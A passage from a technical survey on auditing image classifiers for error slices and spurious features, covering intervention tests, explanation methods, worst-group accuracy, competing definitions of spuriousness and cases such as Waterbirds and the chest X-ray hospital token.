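| Domino, first captioning program | 9% | 20% |
| Domino, second captioning program | 7% | 25% |
| People using AdaVision | 28% | 57% |

The results for Domino exclude 62% of the first program's descriptions and 33% of the second's, because they made no sense or didn't mention the category. One excluded description was "a photo of setup by banana".

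Domino looks much worse here than in the study by Johnson and colleagues, probably because in that study people wrote the descriptions and the model made many more errors. ImageNet's validation set has only 50 images per category, so a classifier with 90% accuracy on brooms leaves about five errors to cluster. The comparison also favours AdaVision somewhat, because Gao and colleagues used the five descriptions per category that had produced the most failures.

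People had found the AdaVision groups while testing ViT-H/14, but ResNet-50 failed on them even more often, so many of these groups may be difficult for image classifiers in general. The descriptions still helped fix ViT-H/14's errors. Further training on 20 images from each group raised its accuracy on other images from those groups from 73% to 91%, compared with 83% after training on the same number of ordinary images from the six categories.

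### Letting language models write and check descriptions

Language models can propose descriptions as well as help test them. *LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) takes the difference between the average embeddings of a class's correctly and wrongly classified images. It retrieves the sentences closest to that difference and gives them to GPT-4o, which suggests attributes that the misclassified images may lack. For waterbirds, the sentences mentioned docks and the ocean. LADDER then checks whether the error rate on waterbirds without water is at least ten percentage points higher than on all waterbirds.

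A language model can also write descriptions before anyone has seen an error. *Classifier-to-Bias* (Guimard, D'Incà et al., 2025) gives the language model only a text description of the classification task, then retrieves images for each suggestion and runs the classifier on them. This avoids the distortion from selecting errors, but it can find only weaknesses that the language model proposes. The agent in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) also designs its own experiments.

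Automated tests need as much scrutiny as the descriptions they check. The test in *GH-ESD* scores how well each object matches a sentence and keeps the sentence if errors rise with the score. It accepted "dumpsters that visually resemble trucks" and rejected "very distant cars", for which the trend was inconsistent. There were too few examples of cars largely hidden by trees for the test to give a result. However, the test sorts the objects by score, measures the trend in many short stretches and uses the steepest, which may be steep by chance. It could also reject a sentence for which the model nearly always fails, since the error rate would have little room to rise. A version that required a statistically significant correlation agreed with expert-defined faults about as well as the original test did.

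An example in *VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily an interactive test can go wrong. The tool uses language models to explain a detector's errors and lets users search the explanations. One expert suspected that snow made cars harder to detect, searched for snowy scenes and adjusted a slider until the group contained five false alarms and eight missed cars. The tool then added correct detections with embeddings close to those of the errors, but only three, judging by the reported precision of 0.38 and recall of 0.27. Snow may well make cars harder to detect, but a group assembled from errors will show poor performance even if it doesn't. Explanations could also be wrong. According to one, the detector mistook towels and pillows for parts of a dog, when the more likely problem was that they hid part of the dog.

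Jhaveri and colleagues gave 11 language models a version of Wason's task and found that, like his participants, the models often tested only examples that fitted their current guess. In the six models that reasoned in writing before answering, prompts to consider opposites or a complementary rule raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. An auditor can similarly ask a language model for images that would prove a description wrong.

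Even with the right evidence, a language model may draw the wrong conclusion. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to find a hidden fault in simulated gene networks. In 91% of the relevant sessions, the models ran an experiment that could separate the true fault from a rival, but they named the right fault in only 30% of those sessions. When given a complete record of experiments and the results to expect from each of two possible faults, they chose correctly 88% to 100% of the time. Without the expected results, they chose correctly 51% to 74% of the time. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, and newer ones may do better.

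This suggests writing down what each rival description predicts before asking a language model to judge between them. "Broccoli on pizza" predicts normal accuracy on broccoli in pasta, while "broccoli mixed into a cooked dish" predicts low accuracy. If the difference is small, an ordinary significance test is safer than the language model's judgement. In the gene experiments, the models correctly identified cases where the two predictions were too close to tell apart only 30% to 53% of the time, and usually picked whichever prediction was numerically closer.

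## Finding out whether the model relies on a correlated feature

A correct description of where a model fails does not establish why it fails, and the remedy depends on the cause. A bird detector that misses birds in images without sky may rely on the sky, or its training set may contain few examples of the species that appear in such images.

### Three causes of an error slice

From a survey of published failures, Eyuboglu and colleagues distinguish three common causes:

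- **Learned correlation.** The label correlates with another attribute, and the model relies on that attribute. One skin-lesion classifier did poorly on malignant lesions photographed with coloured bandages, which appear more often with benign ones.
- **Rare subgroup.** The training set contains few examples of some kind of image. Models that look for hip fractures did worse on cervical fractures, an uncommon type in one hospital's X-rays.
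- **Wrong training labels.** Annotators or labelling programs made more mistakes on one group than on the rest, and the model learned from those mistakes. Programs that label medical scans automatically can miss a whole group of patients.

Eyuboglu and colleagues know the cause of the errors in each of their test cases because they created it on purpose. An auditor has to tell the possible causes apart, and could look for the following evidence.

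| Cause | In the training set | In the errors | If only the suspected feature changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned correlation | The feature is much more common in one class | Misses without the feature, false alarms with it | The prediction often changes |
| Rare subgroup | Few examples of the group | Errors on the group, often with varied wrong answers | The prediction rarely changes |
| Wrong training labels | Rechecking finds many wrong labels in the group | The model repeats the annotators' mistake | The prediction rarely changes |

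Counting training images doesn't separate the first two causes, because a strong correlation makes exceptions to it rare. In the invented test of the bird detector, the correlation between bird and sky is 0.8, and only 10% of the bird pictures lack sky. Eyuboglu and colleagues created correlations of up to 0.8 and rare subgroups that made up 1% to 10% of a class, so birds without sky would fit both definitions. Collecting more of these birds doesn't separate the causes either, because it both makes the group less rare and weakens the correlation.

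Another approach is to break the correlation in the test set. The survey describes hip-fracture detectors whose developers chose test cases so that fractures no longer correlated with attributes such as the patient's age, the scanner or the hospital department. Performance fell almost to the level of guessing. This is strong evidence that the detectors relied on at least one of these attributes, but the auditor has to change one feature at a time to find out which.

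### Removing the feature, adding it and showing it alone

CB-SLICE changes a concept inside a bottleneck model. With an ordinary classifier, the auditor has to change the picture or find pictures that differ in the right way. There are three such interventions:

- **Remove the feature.** Take birds that the detector recognises against the sky, and replace the sky. If the detector now misses the bird, the sky was *necessary* for the correct answer.
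- **Add the feature.** Take pictures with neither bird nor sky that the detector gets right, and put sky into them. If it now reports a bird, the sky was *sufficient* to change the answer in that setting.
- **Show the feature alone.** Give the detector pictures of empty sky. If it reports a bird, the sky is sufficient without help from anything else.

A feature can be necessary without being sufficient, or sufficient without being necessary. Suppose a detector gives points for a bird's body and for sky, and reports a bird if the total reaches a threshold. The four invented detectors below all recognise a bird against the sky.

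| Points for body | Points for sky | Threshold | Bird without sky | Sky without bird | Sky is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 4 | Missed | Correctly rejected | Necessary |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Found | False alarm | Sufficient |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Missed | False alarm | Both |
| 3 | 2 | 2.5 | Found | Correctly rejected | Neither |

An auditor who only removes the sky will miss that the detector in the second row relies on it, and one who only shows empty skies will miss the same problem in the first row. In the last row, neither test changes the detector's answer, but removing the sky lowers its score from 5 to 3. This detector would find a blurred bird worth 2 points against the sky but miss it without the sky. Auditors should therefore record the model's scores as well as its answers.

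### When an edit changes more than the feature

Removing part of a picture means putting something else in its place, and the replacement can affect the prediction. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, studied this by blacking out small squares in ImageNet pictures. When they did this to a photograph of a flatworm, ResNet-50 classified it as a crossword puzzle. Across many pictures, the model's predictions shifted towards "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton".

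ResNet-50 soon changed its answers even when the researchers blacked out the least relevant squares first, so the black squares themselves probably caused many of the changes. With a quarter of the picture blacked out, most of its new answers had little relation to the original one. An auditor who blacks out the sky and sees the prediction change could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model relies on the sky.

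*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, makes the general point that filling a region with a fixed colour doesn't necessarily remove information.

Vision transformers can avoid this problem. They divide a picture into patches and process the patches as a set, so an auditor can leave some out without replacing them. In tests by Jain and colleagues, a transformer with patches removed usually kept its original answer or gave a related one. Training ResNet-50 on pictures with half their squares blacked out also reduced the problem, but the retrained network is a different model from the one being audited.

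For other networks, a control edit helps to isolate the feature's effect. Suppose the bird detector recognises 200 birds in pictures that show both sky and ground. After an auditor replaces the sky with foliage, it recognises 120 of them, a loss of 40 percentage points. If the auditor instead replaces an equal area of ground with foliage, it recognises 190, a loss of five points. About 35 points of the 40-point loss then come from changing the sky rather than from editing itself.

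Foliage may also hide birds or suggest that the picture has no birds, so the auditor should repeat the test with other replacements. The choice of replacement can greatly affect the result. Jain and colleagues tried eight fill colours with LIME, a method that removes parts of a picture to find which ones matter to the model. For ResNet-50, the parts LIME ranked highest with one colour overlapped with those it ranked highest with another barely more than randomly chosen parts would.

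### From correlated to harmful features

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) looked for real photographs that show a suspected spurious feature without the object that usually accompanies it. They preferred these to edited images partly because masking an object leaves its outline visible, while covering it with a box can hide much of the scene.

Their definitions use two sets. Cₖ is the set of all images that contain an object of class k, such as a hummingbird, and S is the set of all images that contain a feature s, such as a bird feeder. Cₖ ∩ S contains the images with both, and S \ Cₖ contains those with a feeder but no hummingbird.

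| The feature is | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated | Cₖ ∩ S and S \ Cₖ both contain images, and the feature often appears with the class | Feeders often appear with hummingbirds, but some have no hummingbird |
| Spurious | The classifier has learned the feature as a sign of class k | A feeder raises the score for "hummingbird" |
| Harmful | The feature alone makes the classifier predict k on images in S \ Cₖ | The classifier labels an empty feeder "hummingbird" |

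The set condition in the first row is weak, since most features sometimes appear with an object and sometimes without it. The definition therefore depends mainly on the word "often", for which it sets no threshold. Neuhaus and colleagues also call a feature spurious as soon as the classifier uses it as a sign of the class. They allow that some of these uses are harmless, because people rely on context too, so whether the reliance is wrong has to be judged separately.

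Harmful features come in two forms. In a *spurious class extension*, the classifier predicts class k for images that contain the object or the feature (Cₖ ∪ S), when it should do so only for images that contain the object (Cₖ). The empty feeder is an example. With a *spurious shared feature*, two classes share a feature that is more common in one of them. Jets of water appear with both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats in the training set, so the classifier labels many fountains as fireboats.

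The feeder can cause both kinds of error. Classifiers labelled some photographs of bees on a feeder as "hummingbird", although ImageNet has a bee category.

An ordinary test may not reveal a class extension. In ImageNet's training set, hummingbird feeders appear only in pictures labelled "hummingbird". If the test set follows the same pattern, a classifier that relies on the feeder makes no extra errors for a slice discovery method to find, so the search has to start from the model rather than from its errors.

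### Finding the features with neural PCA

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. Neuhaus and colleagues applied it to the evidence that a classifier uses for one class. Their network has 2,048 numbers in its last layer before the output. To score class k, it multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the products. Let ψₖ(x) be the list of these products for image x, and let ψ̄ₖ be the average of ψₖ(x) over the training images of class k.

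PCA finds directions vₗ in which the lists vary within the class. For hummingbirds, one direction might separate pictures with feeders from those without. The contribution of direction l to the score of image x is

αₗ(x) = (sum of the entries of vₗ) × (vₗ · (ψₖ(x) − ψ̄ₖ))

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The contributions add up to the difference between the image's score and the class average.

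For example, if that layer had two numbers instead of 2,048 and ψₖ(x) − ψ̄ₖ were (2, 1), the image would score 3 points above average. With directions (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8), the contributions would be 1.4 × 2.2 = 3.08 and 0.2 × (−0.4) = −0.08. Nearly all of the 3 points come from the first direction, and a person can look at other images with a large contribution from that direction to see what they share.

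The search then had four steps:

1. For each class, keep the 128 directions with the most variation.
2. For each direction, start from a plain grey image and adjust it to increase that direction's contribution. This requires a network like Barlow's, trained to withstand misleading changes, because an ordinary one would produce meaningless noise.
3. Keep the ten directions whose generated images the network most confidently assigns to the class.
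4. Show a person each generated image, the five training images with the largest contributions, and heatmaps of the regions responsible. The person marks the direction as spurious if the generated image mainly shows something other than the class object, the training images consistently show the same thing, and the heatmaps fall mostly outside the class object.

The image generated for the feeder direction showed a feeder and no hummingbird. Feeders were clearly visible in 15% of the hummingbird training images and partly visible in another 15%.

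One person checked all 1,000 classes in about 13 hours and marked 337 directions. After a second person reviewed them, 322 spurious features in 233 classes remained.

### Testing the features on real photographs

Neuhaus and colleagues then searched nine million photographs for ones that showed a feature without its class object. They built a test set, Spurious ImageNet, with 75 photographs for each of 100 of the features. They included a photograph only if two people agreed that it contained the feature but not the class object, and at least two of four classifiers still predicted the class.

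These photographs show that a feature can lead a classifier to predict a class even when the object is absent. They don't show how often this happens, because the researchers kept only photographs that at least two classifiers had misclassified.

The test set is more useful for comparing models. A model's AUC for a class is the fraction of pairs in which a photograph that shows the object gets a higher score for the class than one that shows only the feature. ConvNeXt-L, a large network, averaged 0.80 across classes when trained only on ImageNet, so the photograph without the object scored higher in about one pair in five. The same design averaged 0.91 when it was first trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with many more categories.

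Part of this improvement may come from the extra categories. A standard ImageNet classifier must choose one of 1,000 labels, none of which is "bird feeder", so "hummingbird" may be the closest available label. ImageNet-21k has a category for bird feeders, and also for flags and eucalyptus, which had triggered the labels "flagpole" and "koala". But the lack of a suitable label doesn't explain the errors on images of bees on feeders, since "bee" was available.

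The researchers also deleted the positive contributions of the spurious directions inside the network. For the network used in the search, the average AUC rose from 0.63 to 0.76, while ImageNet accuracy fell only from 57.4% to 56.8%. In some of the pictures that the network no longer classified correctly, cropping had removed the object, such as a hockey puck, so the network had presumably relied on the surroundings before.

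### Can explanations reveal an unknown feature?

Interventions require a suspect. Developers had hoped that explanation methods, which try to show what a trained model bases its answers on, would reveal features that nobody had thought of. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested three kinds:

- *Feature attribution* produces a heatmap of the pixels that most affected the prediction.
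- *Concept activation* scores how much the prediction depends on a concept that the user defines.
- *Training point ranking* lists the training images that most influenced the prediction.

The researchers planted an artefact in one class of the training images: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. The models had to estimate age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis in knee X-rays or recognise dog breeds. To check that a model had learned the artefact, they added it to other images and measured

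spurious score = P(model predicts class j after the artefact is added | it did not predict j before)

where j is the class with the planted artefact. They counted a model as relying on the artefact if its score was above 0.85, and as sound if it was below 0.1 for every artefact and class.

Heatmaps highlighted the tag in models that relied on it, but often also in models that ignored it. The researchers compared each heatmap with an ideal one that marked only the tag, scoring similarity on a scale where 1 means identical. On dog pictures, the simplest heatmap method scored 0.71 for models that relied on the tag and 0.76 for models that ignored it. Someone who trusted these heatmaps would be as likely to conclude that a model relied on the tag when it didn't as when it did. Concept scores seemed less prone to false alarms. None of the heatmap methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

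A user who doesn't know about the tag may look only at images without it. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the explanations for such images didn't show that anything was wrong. Their heatmap scores support this less clearly than their experiment with people does. For three of the four heatmap methods, the similarity between heatmaps from faulty and sound models was 0.32 to 0.42, and the researchers describe scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity. The heatmaps did differ, but perhaps not in a way that people could interpret.

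In the experiment, 200 people rated on a scale from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. About half had trained a machine learning model before. People who didn't know about possible artefacts gave the faulty model a median rating of 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation. The explanations made them more cautious, but not enough to reject the model. Among people who knew about possible artefacts, only those shown concept scores rejected it, giving it a median rating of 2.

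### A classifier that reads explanations

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations can contain information that people don't notice. For each artefact, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They then trained a classifier to tell from a single explanation which kind of model it came from. The score is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from 60 models kept out of its training, and guessing would give 50%.

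The models had to recognise simple shapes in two sets of computer-generated images.

| Explanation | Accuracy on dSprites | Accuracy on 3dshapes |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Influential training images | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Extracted concepts | 71–74% | 57–72% |

On 3dshapes, the faulty models could be identified from their heatmaps at least 98% of the time, even when the images lacked the artefact and belonged to an unaffected class. People could see nothing suspicious in these heatmaps.

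The result helps to explain the weak similarities that Adebayo and colleagues measured, but it doesn't give auditors a way to find an unknown artefact. Cardozo and colleagues trained their classifier on explanations from 70 models with the same artefact and 70 without it. An auditor who could do that would already suspect a particular artefact, and could test whether a model relies on it with much less work by adding it to some images, as Adebayo and colleagues did to calculate their spurious score.

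### An agent that proposes and tests attributes

An AI agent can do both jobs, proposing an attribute and testing it. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* introduced one called SAIA, built on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It works in rounds:

1. SAIA looks at images that the model scores highly for an object, then proposes attributes that might affect the score.
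2. It generates or edits images to test these proposals and settles on a conclusion, such as "teddy bears score higher in educational settings".
3. A separate copy of the language model writes prompts for ten images that should score high if the conclusion is right and ten that should score low. All 20 include the object, but only the first ten have the attribute.
4. If the scores of the two groups don't differ enough, SAIA looks for the reason and starts again. With the teddy bears, it found that the highest scores came from pictures of children playing with the bear, whatever the setting.

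SAIA can run up to ten rounds but usually stopped after two to four. Ten rounds cost about $3.

The researchers tested SAIA on 130 artificial models deliberately built to rely on 18 kinds of attribute, including colour, material, background, and the age or gender of a person in the picture. Each model combined an object detector with an attribute detector and lowered its score if the attribute was missing. SAIA's descriptions predicted the models' behaviour better with each round and came close to the accuracy of the true descriptions. When the reliance was strong, a language model judge rated SAIA's description above a rival method's in 59% to 62% of comparisons, a modest lead given that 50% would mean no difference.

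SAIA had more difficulty with ten further models, each built to rely on two attributes. It found both attributes in four of the five models that required them together, such as a detector for wooden benches on beaches. It found both in only one of the five models for which either attribute was enough, perhaps because it stopped after finding the first. A similar agent without the checking step never found both.

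These tests provide little evidence about whether a feature can trigger a prediction without the object. The artificial models gave a low score whenever the object was absent, and SAIA's checks compared images that all contained it. A classifier that recognises hummingbirds with or without a feeder, but also labels empty feeders "hummingbird", could pass such a check. To catch this error, an auditor would also have to test images without the object.

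Image generators can also mislead the agent. Asked for a person wearing a tie, one almost always drew a man, which makes it hard to tell whether a tie detector relies on the tie or the man. The researchers therefore repeated five of SAIA's findings about widely used models with real photographs. The scores moved in the same direction each time, but by different amounts:

| Model and object | Suspected attribute | Generated images: with / without | Real photographs: with / without |
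|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | Classroom | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | Traditional laboratory | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | Pedestrian crossing | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

The seemingly alarming result for pedestrians from the object detector YOLOv8 may not be due only to the missing crossing, because people away from a crossing may also be smaller, farther away or partly hidden in real photographs. The generated images have their own flaws, so agreement between the two kinds of image is better evidence than either result alone.

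### Worst-group accuracy

Once researchers suspect a particular feature, they can build a test set around it and compare many models. The best-known example is Waterbirds, which consists of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto pictures of water or land. In the training set, most birds appear on their usual background. Bird type and background define four groups, and worst-group accuracy is the model's lowest accuracy on any of them.

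The following figures are invented, but the shares are close to those in the Waterbirds training set.

| Group | Share of images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 73% | 99% |
| Landbirds on water | 4% | 80% |
| Waterbirds on water | 22% | 95% |
| Waterbirds on land | 1% | 60% |

This model's average accuracy is 97%, but its worst-group accuracy is only 60%.

Low worst-group accuracy doesn't prove that the model relies on the correlated feature, because the worst group may be difficult for another reason. Researchers can get stronger evidence by pasting similar birds onto both backgrounds, but they don't have this control with ordinary photographs. In a set of celebrity faces, for example, blond men may be harder to classify because their hair tends to be shorter or darker, even if the model ignores gender.

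Sarridis and colleagues (2026) tested 194 CLIP-type models on celebrity faces, where hair colour correlates with gender, and on UrbanCars, where a car's type correlates with both its background and a nearby object. Models with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to have higher worst-group accuracy on the faces (a rank correlation of 0.68), but the link was much weaker on UrbanCars (0.27).

In 26 comparisons between models that differed only in size, the larger model scored on average 2.6 points higher on ImageNet and 4.2 points lower on the worst group in UrbanCars. The effect on worst-group accuracy varied widely, with the larger model doing better in 12 comparisons and worse in 13. For example, a larger version of SigLIP2 raised ImageNet accuracy from 79% to 82% but lowered worst-group accuracy from 82% to 34%.

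The differences between groups may explain why size doesn't help reliably. Model size correlated more strongly with accuracy when both the background and the nearby object matched the type of car (a rank correlation of 0.52) than when both conflicted with it (0.16). Sarridis and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at exploiting context, which helps only if the context points to the right answer.

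The amount of training data was a more consistent predictor, with a correlation of about 0.5 whether the context matched or conflicted. The evidence on data quality is less clear. Sarridis and colleagues found that models trained on a curated collection of about two billion image-text pairs averaged 79% on the worst group in UrbanCars, while models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size averaged 54%. They attribute the whole gap to curation. But models trained on DFN-2B, another curated collection of that size, averaged 63%, about the same as those trained on the loosely filtered LAION-2B. Model design may explain part of the difference.

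The study covers public models with up to 3.6 billion parameters, so larger and proprietary models may behave differently. It also tests only correlations that researchers already knew about. A model with high worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars may still rely on other correlations, for example by labeling an empty feeder "hummingbird".

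## Deciding whether a feature the model relies on is spurious

An auditor who has shown that a bird detector relies on the sky still has to decide whether that is a fault. After all, a birdwatcher who sees a distant speck overhead can reasonably guess that it is a bird. Researchers have proposed several formal definitions of spuriousness, but none settles the question on its own.

### Three formal definitions

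In statistics, a correlation between two things is spurious if neither causes the other. It may be due to chance or to a third factor that causes both. In Bell and Wang's example, the height of the tides and the brightness of the night rise and fall together because both depend on the phase of the moon, but lighting up the sky would not change the tides. A common test of causation is to change one thing and see whether the other changes.

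For the bird detector, the result of this test depends on how the photographs were taken. Adding a bird to a landscape doesn't add any sky, so the correlation seems non-causal. But if a photographer notices a bird overhead and points the camera upwards, the bird is the reason the picture contains sky, so the correlation is causal, although many people would still call it spurious.

Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, define spurious correlations in terms of training-image attributes that are "non-predictive" of the label and occur with more than one label. A model that uses such an attribute to predict one of these labels will be wrong on images that have the attribute but a different label.

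Sky occurs in pictures with and without birds, but it is predictive in the ordinary sense, since sky alone gives the right answer for 90% of the pictures in the invented test. Ye and colleagues may use "non-predictive" to mean that sky will not predict the label elsewhere, or that it should not count as evidence, but then someone has to decide this before applying the definition. The condition about several labels doesn't separate good features from bad ones either. Wings meet it because they appear on birds, bats and aeroplanes, while hummingbird feeders mislead classifiers but don't meet it, because they come with only one label in ImageNet's training set.

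Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define a property of the model instead of the data. Let Z be something that should not affect the prediction, and let X(z) be the picture as it would have been if Z had the value z and everything else had stayed the same. A model f is *counterfactually invariant* to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

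with exceptions allowed only in cases that have zero probability. A detector that changes its answer when foliage replaces the sky is not invariant to sky. But it would also change its answer if someone removed the bird's wings, and nobody would object to that. The auditor has to choose Z, and Veitch and colleagues call this choice a judgement that depends on the particular use.

| Definition | Test for sky | Result |
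|---|---|---|
| Statistical | Is the correlation between sky and birds non-causal? | It depends on why the photographers included the sky |
| Attribute-based | Is sky non-predictive, and does it occur with several labels? | It occurs with both labels, but it predicts them well |
| Counterfactual invariance | Does the prediction change if only the sky changes? | Yes, but this is a fault only if sky should not matter |

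Veitch and colleagues also derive a check that needs no edited pictures. When the label determines part of what the picture shows, as a bird's presence does in bird photographs, an invariant model's predictions must be unrelated to Z among images with the same label. The bird detector fails this check because its misses and false alarms both depend on whether the picture shows sky.

Like low worst-group accuracy, a failed check doesn't prove that the model relies on the feature, because birds without sky may be harder to spot for other reasons. The assumed direction of causation also matters. When Veitch and colleagues trained a text classifier with a penalty meant for the opposite causal direction, it became more sensitive to the wording it was supposed to ignore.

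Invariance can also discard useful information. Suppose a model predicts how many readers will find a product review helpful, and its developers want it to ignore the review's tone. Enthusiastic customers may write more detailed reviews, and detail makes a review more helpful. A model invariant to tone would have to ignore any detail that comes from enthusiasm, even if that detail predicted helpfulness in every setting.

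### Four standards in 287 papers

Bell and Wang examined how machine learning researchers decide in practice whether a feature is spurious. They searched for papers on spurious correlations, spurious features and shortcuts, derived a set of categories from 65 of them, and applied the categories to 222 more.

| Standard | Features that a model should use | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Generalising to new data | Those that still predict the label in unseen data | 126 (44%) |
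| Relevance | Those that matter to the task | 104 (36%) |
| Avoiding harm | Those that cause no social or ethical harm | 80 (28%) |
| Human-likeness | Those that a person would use for the same task | 53 (18%) |
| Causal definition | Those with a causal link to the label | 12 (4%) |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because many papers appeal to several standards. Researchers often left their standard vague, so the counts depend partly on how Bell and Wang interpreted each paper.

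The argument for judging features by generalisation is practical, because developers want a model to work on new pictures, and a feature that stops predicting the label will cause errors there, as pasture does when a cow is on a beach. But no feature predicts its label in every possible collection of pictures. A beak would be a poor sign of a bird among platypuses and rubber ducks, and a correlation may hold in another city but not on another continent. Researchers therefore have to say which new data they mean, and Bell and Wang found that they rarely do. This standard can also conflict with the statistical definition, which depends on causation, since moonlight would help predict next year's tides without causing them.

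An advantage of relevance as a criterion is that an auditor can apply it before anything goes wrong. Waterbirds, for example, is based on the assumption that the background has no bearing on whether a bird is a waterbird. Ye and colleagues similarly treat backgrounds, textures and secondary objects as non-essential. But what counts as relevant depends on the available labels. One ImageNet photograph shows a person posing with a tench, a freshwater fish. ImageNet has the label "tench" but not "angler" or "person", so only the fish counts as relevant. If the label were "angler", the person would be the main object and the fish would be context.

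Extra labels don't fully solve this problem. Neuhaus and colleagues found that networks trained on ImageNet-21k, which has labels for feeders and flags, relied less on spurious features but still used them.

The best-known example of the human-likeness standard is the dispute over texture. Geirhos and colleagues, whom Bell and Wang quote, found that image classifiers rely heavily on textures such as fur and skin, whereas people rely more on shape. They argued that a rule based only on texture fails to capture object recognition as people understand it. Most people would probably call a cat's outline filled with elephant skin a cat, while a network that relied on texture would classify it as an elephant.

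It isn't obvious that the network's use of texture is spurious. Skin is part of an elephant, so by the relevance standard it could be a core feature, although Ye and colleagues count texture as non-essential. Texture also predicts the label well in ordinary photographs, but it may fail in line drawings, which omit most of it. The remaining objection is that people see differently, but this requires a settled account of how people see. Bell and Wang point out that most psychological research uses participants from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, and that some central findings about visual perception changed substantially when researchers repeated the studies elsewhere. Imitating people may also be undesirable, for instance if the aim is to detect diseases that doctors miss.

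The harm standard covers correlations that are true but objectionable. Most nurses are women and most chief executives of large companies are men. An image generator that draws only female nurses and male executives matches these facts more closely than one that draws equal numbers, but critics can fairly accuse it of reinforcing stereotypes. To apply the standard, someone has to decide whether the pictures should reflect the world as it is or as it could be. Sometimes the harm is slight. In a widely used set of celebrity photographs, 95% of the blond people are women, so hair-colour classifiers tend to use gender. Researchers call this correlation spurious because gender is a sensitive attribute, though Bell and Wang doubt that it does much harm to how people are represented.

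### The metal token on chest X-rays

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the clinical center of the US National Institutes of Health. Its AUC, the share of pairs in which a patient with pneumonia scores higher than one without, was 0.93 on new X-rays from these two hospitals and 0.82 on X-rays from Indiana.

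The pneumonia rate was 34% at Mount Sinai and 1% at NIH, the two training hospitals. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.86 for predicting pneumonia. A separate network trained to identify the hospital was correct on more than 99.9% of the X-rays from each. Heatmaps for that network highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side.

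Two papers, one by Bell and Wang and the other by Ye and colleagues, say that the pneumonia network used the token. Zech and colleagues showed only that the network that identified the hospital detected it. Their better evidence that the pneumonia network exploited signs of the hospital came from another experiment. They built training sets in which 5% of all patients had pneumonia, but varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

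| Pneumonia rate in training: Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at these hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.64 |

The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of its X-rays showed pneumonia, but the pattern is clear. As the hospital became more predictive of pneumonia, the network did better at the training hospitals and worse elsewhere. The network could identify the hospital without the token. On average, 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH X-ray were each enough to do so with at least 95% certainty.

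If a pneumonia network did rely on the token, all four standards would give a reason to object, but each reason depends on the circumstances.

| Standard | Objection to the token | When the objection weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Generalising | Other hospitals have different tokens and pneumonia rates | Doctors use the network only at the training hospitals, and the rates stay the same |
| Relevance | The token is not part of the lungs or the disease | The task is to sort X-rays by hospital |
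| Human-likeness | A radiologist would not read a token as a sign of pneumonia | Doctors may consider how common pneumonia is where the patient is being treated |
| Avoiding harm | Doctors may trust the network too much and miss ill patients | Nobody uses the output to treat patients |

The standard developers choose also affects what they do next. Developers who worry about generalisation will test the network at more hospitals, while those who worry about relevance may crop the images to the lungs. Cropping probably wouldn't be enough, because so many regions of an image reveal which hospital it came from.

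In other cases the standards lead to different conclusions. Hospitals often use portable scanners for patients who are too ill to go to the radiology department. A network that learned to associate these scanners with pneumonia might also do well at new hospitals, and so pass the generalisation standard. Zech and colleagues warn that it could still be of little use. The doctor who ordered the scan already knows that the patient is very ill.

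### Asking crowd workers what belongs to the object

Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, applied a version of the relevance standard to all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They called a feature core if it is always part of the object, and spurious if it is likely to appear with the object but is not part of it. For each class, they selected the five features, each a number in the network's last layer before the output, that contributed most to the prediction. This gave 5,000 class-feature pairs, including 1,160 from an earlier study.

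Five crowd workers judged each pair of a class and a feature. They saw a description of the class, five images with a strong response to the feature, heatmaps of the regions responsible, and altered images that exaggerated the feature. They then said whether the feature was part of the main object, a separate object or the background. The feature was labelled core if the majority chose the main object, and spurious if the majority chose either of the others. This gave 4,370 core pairs and 630 spurious ones. At least one feature was spurious in 357 classes, and all five were spurious in 15 of those.

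The same feature can be core for one class and spurious for another. A feature that seemed to respond to mountains was spurious for the Alpine ibex, a wild goat, and core for "volcano". The spurious labels are less reliable than the core ones. In a second study, workers checked whether the heatmaps for a feature highlighted the same thing across a larger set of images. They confirmed this for 96% of the class-feature pairs labeled core and 87% of those labeled spurious.

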